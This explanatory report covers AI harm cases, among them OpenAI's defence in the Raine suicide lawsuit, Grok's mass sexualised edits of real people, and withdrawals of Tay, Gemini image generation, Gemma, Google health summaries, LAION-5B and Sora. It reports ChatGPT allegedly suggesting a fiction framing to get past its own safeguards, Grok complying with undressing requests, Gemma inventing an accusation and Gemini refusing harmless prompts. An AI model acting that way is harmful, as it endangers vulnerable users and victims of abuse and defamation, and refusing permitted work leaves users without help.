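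OpenAI denied in court on 25 November 2025 that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that, to the extent that anyone could identify a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Futurism. Its lawyers pointed out that OpenAI's policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, PC Gamer reported. They also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described significant risk factors from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

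The company took a gentler tone in public. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) offered the family the company's "deepest sympathies" and said the complaint had quoted selectively from chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. It expressed sympathy in public and assigned blame in court, which resembles the replies in the airline chatbot experiment, though the harm here is far graver.

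Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else and had even accused Adam of breaking its terms by "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

Some of the filing's language is probably routine, since defence lawyers tend to list every argument they might need later, and the passage about misuse is conditional. But OpenAI chose to apply the misuse argument to a child, and the argument has to be sound.

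OpenAI's evidence of earlier risk factors is the strongest part of its argument, because it bears on whether Adam might have died without ChatGPT. But OpenAI knows about those risk factors from what he typed into ChatGPT, so the messages that weaken the family's case on causation also strengthen their case that the harm was foreseeable. Similarly, the 100 referrals show that a safeguard worked many times, but also that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger in conversations that then continued.

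The two sides dispute how much effort it took to get the harmful answers. OpenAI's terms forbid users to get around its safeguards, but the family alleges that ChatGPT itself offered a way around them by indicating that it could discuss the subject if he was asking for a piece of writing. If a jury accepts this, OpenAI will find it very hard to argue that he provoked the output. OpenAI's weakest argument is its appeal to the rule against self-harm, because users most need the product to work properly when they are in the crisis that the rule forbids.

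The case has moved slowly, and no jury appears to have considered the misuse defence yet. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case to 11 others that February and paused them all until a new judge could take over. OpenAI had supported the move. The Raines had opposed it, presumably because their case was the oldest and had the most to lose from a delay. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

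OpenAI and the families are still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, whereas people harmed by a service generally have to prove carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, points out that courts have usually treated software as a service, which favours OpenAI. If the families establish that ChatGPT is a product, a misuse defence becomes much harder. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to product liability only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it.

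In one of the newer cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its improvements. His family alleges that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If the allegation is true, OpenAI could hardly call this provocation, because asking a direct question takes no skill. One case cannot show whether the improvements worked overall, since a model that fails half as often will still fail some people.

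Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over what they call unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also complain that some safeguards are easy to get around. Blaming users is less helpful against the main charge, which concerns what OpenAI promised parents before their children used its products.

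### The best case for the developers

Developers are right that adversarial tests can mislead people about ordinary use. OpenAI chose conversations for its hard tests that were likely to make a model fail, and warned that the error rates were not representative of its average traffic. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is as hard as those in the test, and a model fails 9% of these and none of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.09, or nine in 100,000, so a newspaper that reported "chatbot fails 9% of the time" would overstate the rate by a factor of 1,000.

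But an average failure rate of one in 1,000 is also misleading if the hard conversations are the ones with suicidal teenagers. Developers could address both problems by publishing one rate for ordinary conversations and another for those in which a mistake is most dangerous.

Developers can also point to feared harms that did not occur. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models in ChatGPT, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages over nine months while it watched for misuse. When it released the full model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay alone can't explain why so little happened, because two graduate students at Brown University had published their own full-sized copy in August.

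The GPT-2 case is a fair warning against treating every predicted misuse as a fact, but it has limits. GPT-2 wrote much less convincingly than later models, nine months is a short time to wait, and OpenAI could have missed abuse because it couldn't monitor people running downloaded copies. The larger problem with the comparison is that OpenAI had forecast deliberate abuse by propagandists and spammers, while the Raines and the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported answers that chatbots had already given. A company can reasonably doubt a new forecast because earlier ones failed, but those failures give it no reason to doubt a record of what a chatbot said.

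The argument that safeguards burden people who have done nothing wrong is stronger. When a danger is rare, they make up most of the people affected. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, but wrongly flag 1% of everybody else. It would correctly flag 1.08 million people and wrongly flag about eight million, so nearly nine in ten of its alarms would be false. Those wrongly flagged would include novelists, nurses, students and people grieving for someone who had died by suicide. OpenAI described the same difficulty and compared it to testing for a rare disease.

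The burden on legitimate users depends on how the developer responds to a flagged conversation. A helpline number at the end of an answer takes a novelist a second or two to read. Refusing to discuss suicide at all would stop her work, and might drive away a person who had finally told somebody, even if only a chatbot. Calling the police to eight million homes a week would be absurd. Some newer safeguards seem to burden legitimate users very little. In a later post, OpenAI described giving its models short summaries to help them recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. In its internal tests of everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers produced with and without the summaries. If that holds up outside the company, the burden on legitimate users is a good argument against blanket refusals but a poor one against safeguards of this kind.

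## Grok's sexualised images of real people

Most of the people harmed in the Grok case were not using the chatbot themselves, unlike Adam Raine, who was using ChatGPT. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and, at the time, also owned the social network X, formerly Twitter. Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo, and it posts the result publicly. Around New Year 2026, users had it edit photos of real women and children to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. By a conservative estimate, it posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

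### The warnings of 2025

xAI released Grok Imagine, a generator of images and short videos, on 4 August 2025. One of its four options for turning a picture into a video was "spicy", which an xAI employee said could do nudity. The next day a journalist at The Verge reported that the tool had made topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first try, although she had not asked for nudity.

Fifteen consumer, privacy and children's groups wrote to state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission on 14 August. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's “Grok Imagine”* (2025), describes tests from three days earlier. xAI did not offer Grok Imagine's “spicy” option for real photos that users uploaded, but the tool made nude videos from pictures it had generated itself, some of which could pass for real people. On phones,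 the age check asked for a year of birth and had 2000 already filled in.

The groups' main worry was that xAI could lift the limit on real photos at any time, and that a "torrent" of deepfakes would follow. Their warning proved unusually accurate, although xAI didn't extend the spicy videos exactly as they described. Four months later, it let anyone on X edit real people's photos, and a torrent of deepfakes followed within weeks.

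Grok's image features had already produced nonconsensual sexual images in August 2024, according to Lawfare, and in February 2025 Musk invited users to post their most "unhinged" explicit Grok output.

X's own safety teams also repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The teams had trouble finding whom to tell at xAI, as outside researchers do. For most of 2025, xAI had only two or three people working on AI safety, while OpenAI had dozens. X mainly caught child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known illegal pictures, so it could miss newly edited photos, which wouldn't match anything in the database.

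One person who worked on the image generator saw requests to undress people from spring 2025 onwards, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Much of this account comes from former employees, some anonymous, and neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's detailed questions. But the Post also obtained internal documents, and the safety teams' fears match what happened. In early December, three senior people responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. xAI built its editing tools into X the same month.

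### Counting the images

Users began sending Grok's account large numbers of requests in late December. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. For the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

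Estimates of how many of these images were sexualised vary. Bouchaud collected some 20,000 images for the research group AI Forensics and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them (*Grok Unleashed*). The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of Grok's output and counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*). TechSpot reported that she calculated 85% of Grok's images were sexualised.

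The Times ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that had tested chatbots on eating disorders, drew a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result.

| Estimate | Period | Share sexualised | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
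| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 53% | No total |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | 85% | 6,700 an hour |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January (images analysed: 1 to 7 January) | At least 41%, women only | 1.8 million, or about 8,300 an hour |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 65% | 3 million, or about 11,400 an hour |

The hourly rates are within a factor of two, fairly close given how differently the researchers worked. They differ partly because the Times counted only women, while the Center counted anyone in a sexual pose, in revealing clothes such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's bikini picture would count under the Center's definition. An image also doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so none of these figures is strictly a count of abuse.

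The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and calculated from them that Grok had made more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, chance alone could move that total by about a fifth in either direction, and guessing ages from pictures adds more doubt. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages and reported that 2% of the images it examined showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026). The Center's definition of "sexualised" covers more than child sexual abuse material, and some of the images may have been legal. Some writers have nevertheless since described all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material.

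### Threats, then a paywall

The first reply came from Grok's own account. Fatimah (2026) reported on 3 January, in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, that it had posted "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The account generates its posts automatically, so it is unclear whether anyone at xAI wrote or approved this one. Meanwhile, Musk was answering comments about the pictures with laughing emojis. Winters (2026), writing for the Consumer Federation of America in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, said the images resulted from "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company, not from a chatbot gone rogue.

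An X spokesperson then said that anyone who got Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. X can reasonably punish people who do this, but the threat only covered illegal images, and the law had gaps. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, but creating one did not become a crime until 6 February. The threat also didn't change Grok, which kept producing the images.

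Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments around the world were complaining by 6 January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had contacted X on 5 January and given it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK (Ofcom, 2026).

That Friday, X users who asked Grok to make or edit images began getting a message that they needed a paid subscription, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), though the Times dates the change to Thursday. The number of images fell sharply. But subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images, Futurism noted, and the separate Grok app and website remained free. Critics accused xAI of charging for abuse. A paywall has some value as a safeguard because it slows people down and presumably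 makes them easier to identify, but it doesn't protect women from harassers who subscribe.

### The block on editing real people

Ofcom opened a formal investigation on Monday 12 January. Late that Wednesday, X announced that it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) says the restriction applied to everyone on X, including subscribers. X also promised to block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal, and said xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Reuters' *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk's climbdown* (2026) notes that X did not name those places.

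The wording was narrow, and journalists soon found gaps in it. Conger and colleagues found that the public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Post could still use the app in the United States to make the forbidden kind of picture. A reporter at The Verge used photos of himself and found that Grok still undressed men for free in the app, in the chat window on X and on the website, which didn't require an account (Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes the test).

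In the most systematic check, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person in the photo had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results.

| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

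In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had also told Grok that the person was vulnerable. The later rate was lower, but with so few requests the difference could be chance. Neither company said whether it had changed anything in between. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity, so the test does not show whether Grok would have produced it. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" and did not answer the detailed questions.

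By then, Musk had said he was not aware of any "naked underage images". That could be true without answering the Center, which had counted sexualised pictures of children, not naked ones. He had also said that Grok refused to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might occasionally do something unexpected, in which case xAI would fix the bug at once. The hacking claim is much weaker, because the Reuters reporters simply asked Grok for the images, as most of the public seems to have done.

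Musk and President Trump also presented any attempt to regulate X as an attack on free speech, according to PBS's *When AI Harassment Goes Mainstream* (2026). The argument has some merit when regulators threaten to block a whole social network, because that would also cut off a great deal of lawful speech. Ofcom calls blocking a significant intervention for that reason. But the argument is weak against a limit on undressing strangers in images, because people on X would still be free to say nearly everything they could have said in November, before the editing tools arrived.

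### What changed by the summer

xAI began recruiting for its safety team after the scandal. In April, following an NBC report on further images, X said that it prohibited users from making explicit nonconsensual deepfakes and from using its tools to undress real people.

In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of celebrities and a politician, made without their consent (International Business Times UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*). The site does not show image dates, so some may have been older than the January block, but users had shared others on X only days before. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI refused the prompts that WIRED tried, while Google's Gemini refused one and complied with another. xAI and X did not reply to WIRED, but the images disappeared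 soon afterwards.

Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and fewer such pictures were appearing on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the stricter moderation, which is decent evidence that it was working. Nobody quoted in the article quantified the decline. Henry Ajder, who has tracked sexual deepfakes for nearly a decade, still thought Grok fell short of other mainstream tools. xAI had made the most common abuse harder, but had not brought Grok up to the standard its rivals already met in January.

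Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had broken privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards, and that the companies had not shown that their new safeguards worked.

### The investigations and lawsuits

British law covers only some of these images. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act applies to content that users share with each other or find through a search service, and to pornography. The Act therefore covers a picture that Grok posts on X. It generally doesn't cover the same picture made privately in the Grok app unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the Act requires only an age check. Ofcom said it could not investigate xAI over illegal images made in the standalone service. The UK's privacy regulator opened its own investigation into X and xAI on the day of the update.

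Ofcom planned to audit X and Grok in February and March using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. In its next substantial update on the case, on 14 October in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the inquiry to illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. This fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it immediately. Ofcom set aside the child-safety duties without making findings on them.

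Ofcom had not yet issued even a provisional decision against X, and promised another update before the end of the year. In January the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had said the investigation must not take "months and months". If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

(A News International report, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), also mentions findings that Grok was still making sexualised images. These appear to be the Reuters results from the winter, not something Ofcom discovered.)

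On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and the Commission is examining whether X did this before it added Grok's functions.

The case had still produced no outcome by 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) discussed X's three annual risk reports. None of them assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok belongs in the reports because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it, though X could perhaps argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle's conclusion seems right, because the Grok account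 answers people on X itself.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that same week. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the existing one, and notes that the US government is pressing Europe to enforce less.

Grok kept operating in the United States through January with little federal intervention, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). California's attorney general opened an investigation. The Senate unanimously passed a bill that would let victims sue the people who make such images, but it still needed the House's approval. In February, a group of Democrats in Congress wrote to Musk demanding answers (Salcedo, *Musk Queried by Democrats Over Grok's Role in Explicit Content*, 2026).

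Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in January over explicit deepfakes of herself. A class action filed in a California federal court in March alleges that users also altered pictures of people who appeared to be minors.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI by then. In a May filing, it told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok, which is not an admission of guilt. Although the public had earlier heard about hackers, SpaceX also told investors that Grok's more permissive modes themselves carried a heightened risk of "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

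### What moved the company

The coalition had identified the dangerous change in August 2025, and X's own safety staff had raised the same danger internally, but xAI still added the editing tools to X. The coalition had addressed its letter mostly to people with the power to intervene, and in January Winters was still asking them to do so.

The effects of public anger and official pressure are harder to separate because the two grew together, but the timing suggests that regulators had more influence. X introduced the paywall on or just before Ofcom's deadline, and announced the block two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. The Decoder wrote that it took "massive political intervention" to get any reaction, and Social Media Today attributes the change to threats of regional bans. Kendall, who had an interest in saying so, claimed the change as a victory for the Online Safety Act.

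The form of the restrictions also suggests that the law mattered. X promised its wider block only where such images were illegal, and the app, which Ofcom mostly could not regulate, stayed more permissive than the public account.

Legal pressure can't explain everything, though, because the block on the public account applied worldwide, including in countries where no regulator was threatening X. Everyone could see the pictures on that account, so embarrassment probably played a part too. Press exposure seems to have worked on a smaller scale in June, when the images vanished after WIRED asked about them.

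xAI had little immediate commercial reason to stop. Worldwide downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December, and on 6 January X's head of product boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history. xAI was gaining users so quickly that it probably would not have restricted the feature so soon if it had faced only complaints.

Experts may still have helped once the crisis began. AI Forensics published its figures on the day Ofcom contacted X, and Oh's count was circulating two days later. Officials therefore had numbers to cite while X was deciding what to do. The larger estimates from the Times and the Center appeared on 22 January, too late to influence the block but four days before the European Commission opened its case.

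## Taking a system down and what stays available

xAI never took Grok down. It blocked some kinds of editing on one public account, and people went on making the same pictures in the app and on the website. Companies that do withdraw something often run into a similar problem. A model, the page where people use it and the data behind it are separate things, and switching one off may not affect the others.

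### What each kind of withdrawal switches off

When a developer closes a demo, its servers stop accepting questions, but the company keeps the model's weights and can reopen the demo at any time. If the company has also published the weights, as Meta had with Galactica, closing the demo removes only the easiest way to use them.

A rollback such as OpenAI's with GPT-4o sends users' requests to an earlier version, but it may not affect some business customers, who often stay on one version so that updates don't break their software. To move these customers off the faulty version, the developer also has to retire it.

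Pausing a feature usually leaves the model running. The developer adds a rule, or a second piece of software, that recognises and blocks a type of request. The model can still respond to these requests, so another product that uses the same model without the rule can still offer the feature. Blocking individual queries is narrower, because someone who words the question differently may get the old answer.

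Deleting a dataset or a model file from the site that hosts it stops new downloads from that site, but doesn't affect the copies people already have or anything they have built from them. Someone who trains a downloaded model further on their own examples gets a new file that keeps most of what the original model learned. Deleting a picture from a dataset also doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. To be sure of removing the picture's influence, the developer would have to retrain the model without it.

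### Tay

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, according to Vanian's *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Tay imitated a young American woman. Within hours it was repeating racially and politically charged remarks, and it then began producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft suspended the account after 16 hours, by which time Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, by the count in Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

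On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". On Friday Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He too described a coordinated attack, but he wrote, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time." Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay on varied groups of users, but it had missed the weakness that the attack exploited. Lee's version is better, because a company that puts a chatbot on Twitter to improve by talking to strangers should expect some of them to be hostile.

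Lee said Microsoft would try to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. A week after the launch, the company accidentally reactivated the account during testing and had to suspend it again. Tay never properly returned, but Microsoft kept running XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot that had inspired Tay and had some 40 million users.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini began posting pictures it had made of historical figures with the wrong ethnicity, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. The pictures often downplayed or ignored white people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature.

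The next day a senior vice-president, Prabhakar Raghavan, explained the fault in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Because its users come from all over the world, Google had adjusted the feature to show a range of people for requests such as "someone walking a dog", but it had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become far more restrictive than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts. Raghavan apologised and blamed nobody outside the company.

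Gemini could still answer questions and draw things other than people. Raghavan stressed that the app was separate from Search and from the underlying models, including Imagen 2, which made the pictures. He presumably meant to reassure people, but the separation also shows that Google had switched off very little.

Six months later, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that images of people would gradually return with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers using English. Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. It said it had improved its tests and done more red teaming, but the announcement included no error rates that would let readers check for improvement.

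### Google's health summaries

Google blocked a much smaller part of a product in January 2026. Its search engine often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary links. On 2 January The Guardian reported that health charities and other specialists had checked several of these summaries and found dangerous errors. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. Specialists said this was the opposite of the right advice, because patients who can't keep their weight up may be too weak for treatment.

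Another summary answered a question about the normal range for liver blood tests with many numbers and little context. Normal results vary with age, sex and other factors, so someone with serious liver disease could wrongly conclude from the list that they were healthy and skip a follow-up appointment. This kind of error is hard for a layperson to notice because each number might be correct for some people.

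By 11 January Google had removed its AI summaries for two questions about the normal range in liver tests. The Guardian then searched for slight variations, such as "lft reference range" (liver function test), and still got AI summaries. Google declined to comment on individual removals. It said its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and that in many cases the information was not inaccurate. The summaries about cancer and mental health that the newspaper had criticised stayed up.

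The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, welcomed the removal but worried that Google was dealing with single search results instead of the wider problem of health summaries. That criticism seems fair, because patients can word a question about their blood test in thousands of ways and specialists can check only a few dozen answers. Google would have done more good by removing summaries for blood test results generally until it could show they gave the necessary context.

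### Gemma

Google had less control over Gemma, a family of models whose weights it publishes. People could also try Gemma in AI Studio, Google's website for software developers. In October 2025 the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn found that Gemma, when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, invented an allegation and produced links to fake news articles. She published a letter of complaint on 31 October. Hours later, Google announced it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, as Whitwam reported in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* (2025).

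Google said it had not intended Gemma for factual questions from consumers. Developers could still use the model through an API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), and Google had no control over copies that had already been downloaded.

In a second letter, included in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Blackburn wrote that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, so the model "has not been contained". She also asked Gemini the question about herself, and its answer included no invented crimes. She took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the problem and had chosen not to. She described the episode as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives and told Google to shut its models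 down until it could control them.

She was right that the model remained in circulation, but she went too far in claiming that the removal did "nothing" about it, because AI Studio was an easy place for a curious person to ask Gemma about a senator. Her comparison with Gemini is interesting but weak, since one good answer doesn't show that Gemini never defames anyone, and a company can filter a model it hosts much more reliably than one that strangers run and alter. A fair test of bias would have asked Gemma the same question about many politicians from both parties.

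Google has since put a newer generation of the model, Gemma 4, in AI Studio. The Decoder lists two Gemma 4 models there, and Schmid's *How to use Gemma 4 with the Gemini API and Google AI Studio* recommends the site as the fastest way to try them. Their availability doesn't show whether Gemma 4 still invents accusations.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a dataset compiled by the German nonprofit LAION, was the hardest release to take back. It lists about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators.

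In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a study of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in AI training data. He mostly compared the digital fingerprints, or hashes, of images in the data with child protection groups' lists of known abuse images, so the researchers did not have to view abuse content, and they did not, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

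LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December, the day before the study came out. In its notice, LAION (2023) called the removal temporary and pointed out that it had filtered the links before publishing them. It later complained that it had learned of the study from the press, one day in advance, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because an earlier warning would have let LAION stop downloads sooner. But LAION also had reason to look for such images itself, since chats found by 404 Media show its leaders discussing the possibility that its datasets contained them as early as 2021.

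Taking down the index did not remove the pictures from the web, which was up to the sites hosting them, or delete the copies of the index that people had downloaded. It also did not affect the models. In his study, Thiel called an older version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for making explicit images. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, "We can't take that back. That model is in the hands of many people ..."

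It is uncertain how much the illegal images contributed to what the model could do. Thiel acknowledged that a model can combine what it learns from adult pornography with what it learns from innocent photos of children, but concluded that the abuse images probably still had some influence, particularly where the same victim appeared repeatedly.

LAION reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, after comparing the old index with a list from Thiel and more than 16 million hashes from child protection groups. It removed 2,236 links. LAION (2024) calls this number an upper bound on the links to abuse images, because many of the links were probably dead by then. The bound covers only images the partner organisations already knew about.

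LAION also had to help people clean their old copies without giving them a list of links to child abuse images. Anyone can compare the old index with the new one to see which entries are gone, so LAION removed a much larger set of suspicious entries at the same time, about 65 million in one version and 176 million in a stricter one. Only about one in 29,000 of the links removed in the smaller batch matched a known abuse image. LAION urged everyone to switch to the new dataset but could not force them to.

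The old Stable Diffusion model stayed on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, until the company Runway removed it the day before the reissue. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway a few days earlier why it was still there, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Harris's question may only have sped up an existing plan.

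### Sora and the problem of cause

The same uncertainty is much larger for Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing short AI videos. After it launched in September 2025, critics objected to videos that imitated dead celebrities and copyrighted characters. In November, the campaign group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw the app. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, which at first sight looks like a victory for the critics.

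Criticism doesn't explain the timing of Sora's closure well. When the criticism was loudest, OpenAI added restrictions and kept the app open. In October, for example, it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at the request of his estate. In December it announced a deal to bring Disney's characters to Sora, which would be odd if it was planning to abandon the product on ethical grounds. Downloads then fell over the winter. Video also needs far more computing power than text, and OpenAI linked the closure to its computing needs and to other research, including robotics. That same month, it shelved ChatGPT's adult mode while shifting its attention to productivity tools.

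Cost and competition therefore seem the more likely causes. Criticism may still have contributed indirectly, by adding legal risk and moderation work to a product that was already expensive.

Internal papers from before the decision would be the best evidence, because a company can choose its public reasons afterwards. Without them, outsiders can compare what each explanation predicts:

- If cost was decisive, OpenAI should also have cut expensive products that nobody had complained about, and a cheaper Sora might have survived.
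- If criticism was decisive, the company should have kept the disputed abilities, such as imitating real people, out of its other products too.
- Legal pressure should have left traces in court filings or correspondence with regulators, or led OpenAI to leave the strictest countries first.
- If competition was decisive, OpenAI should have moved Sora's staff and chips to products in which its rivals were strong.

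Rival video generators attracted many of the same complaints. If the profitable ones stayed available, then criticism alone was not enough to shut a product down.

### The cases compared

| Case | Main critics | Time to withdrawal | Reason given | What stayed available | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Twitter users and the press | 16 hours after launch | Coordinated attack | XiaoIce in China | Once, by accident |
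| Galactica, November 2022 | Scientists | Three days after launch | Accounts differ | Weights | No |
| LAION-5B, December 2023 | Stanford researchers | The day LAION heard of the study | Safety check for illegal links | Old copies and trained models | Cleaned version after eight months |
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Users | Three weeks after launch, in the week of the outcry | Inaccurate or offensive images | The rest of Gemini, Imagen 2 | After six months, with new limits |
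| Gemma in AI Studio, October 2025 | A US senator | Hours after her letter | Not intended for consumers' factual questions | API and downloaded weights | Newer version |
| Health summaries, January 2026 | The Guardian, charities and specialists | Within nine days of the report | None | Summaries for reworded searches | Unclear |
| Sora, March 2026 | Campaigners, estates and rights holders | Six months after launch | Computing power and other priorities | API, for some months | Closure announced as permanent |

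All the withdrawals except Sora's came within days of public criticism. The companies acted fastest when they had little to lose. Google earned little from a Gemma demo, and it gave up only a very small part of its search business by removing two summaries.

### How abandonment unfolds

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns to have harmful algorithms abandoned. Most concerned older kinds of system, such as facial recognition, predictive policing and software for allocating welfare benefits, and only four concerned chatbots. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems, although the researchers counted a system as abandoned even if only one of several organisations had stopped using it.

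The team built a timeline for each case from news stories, court papers and social media posts, and identified six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. They noted that campaigns often skip or repeat some phases. One example is Tessa, the chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association, which gave people dieting advice.

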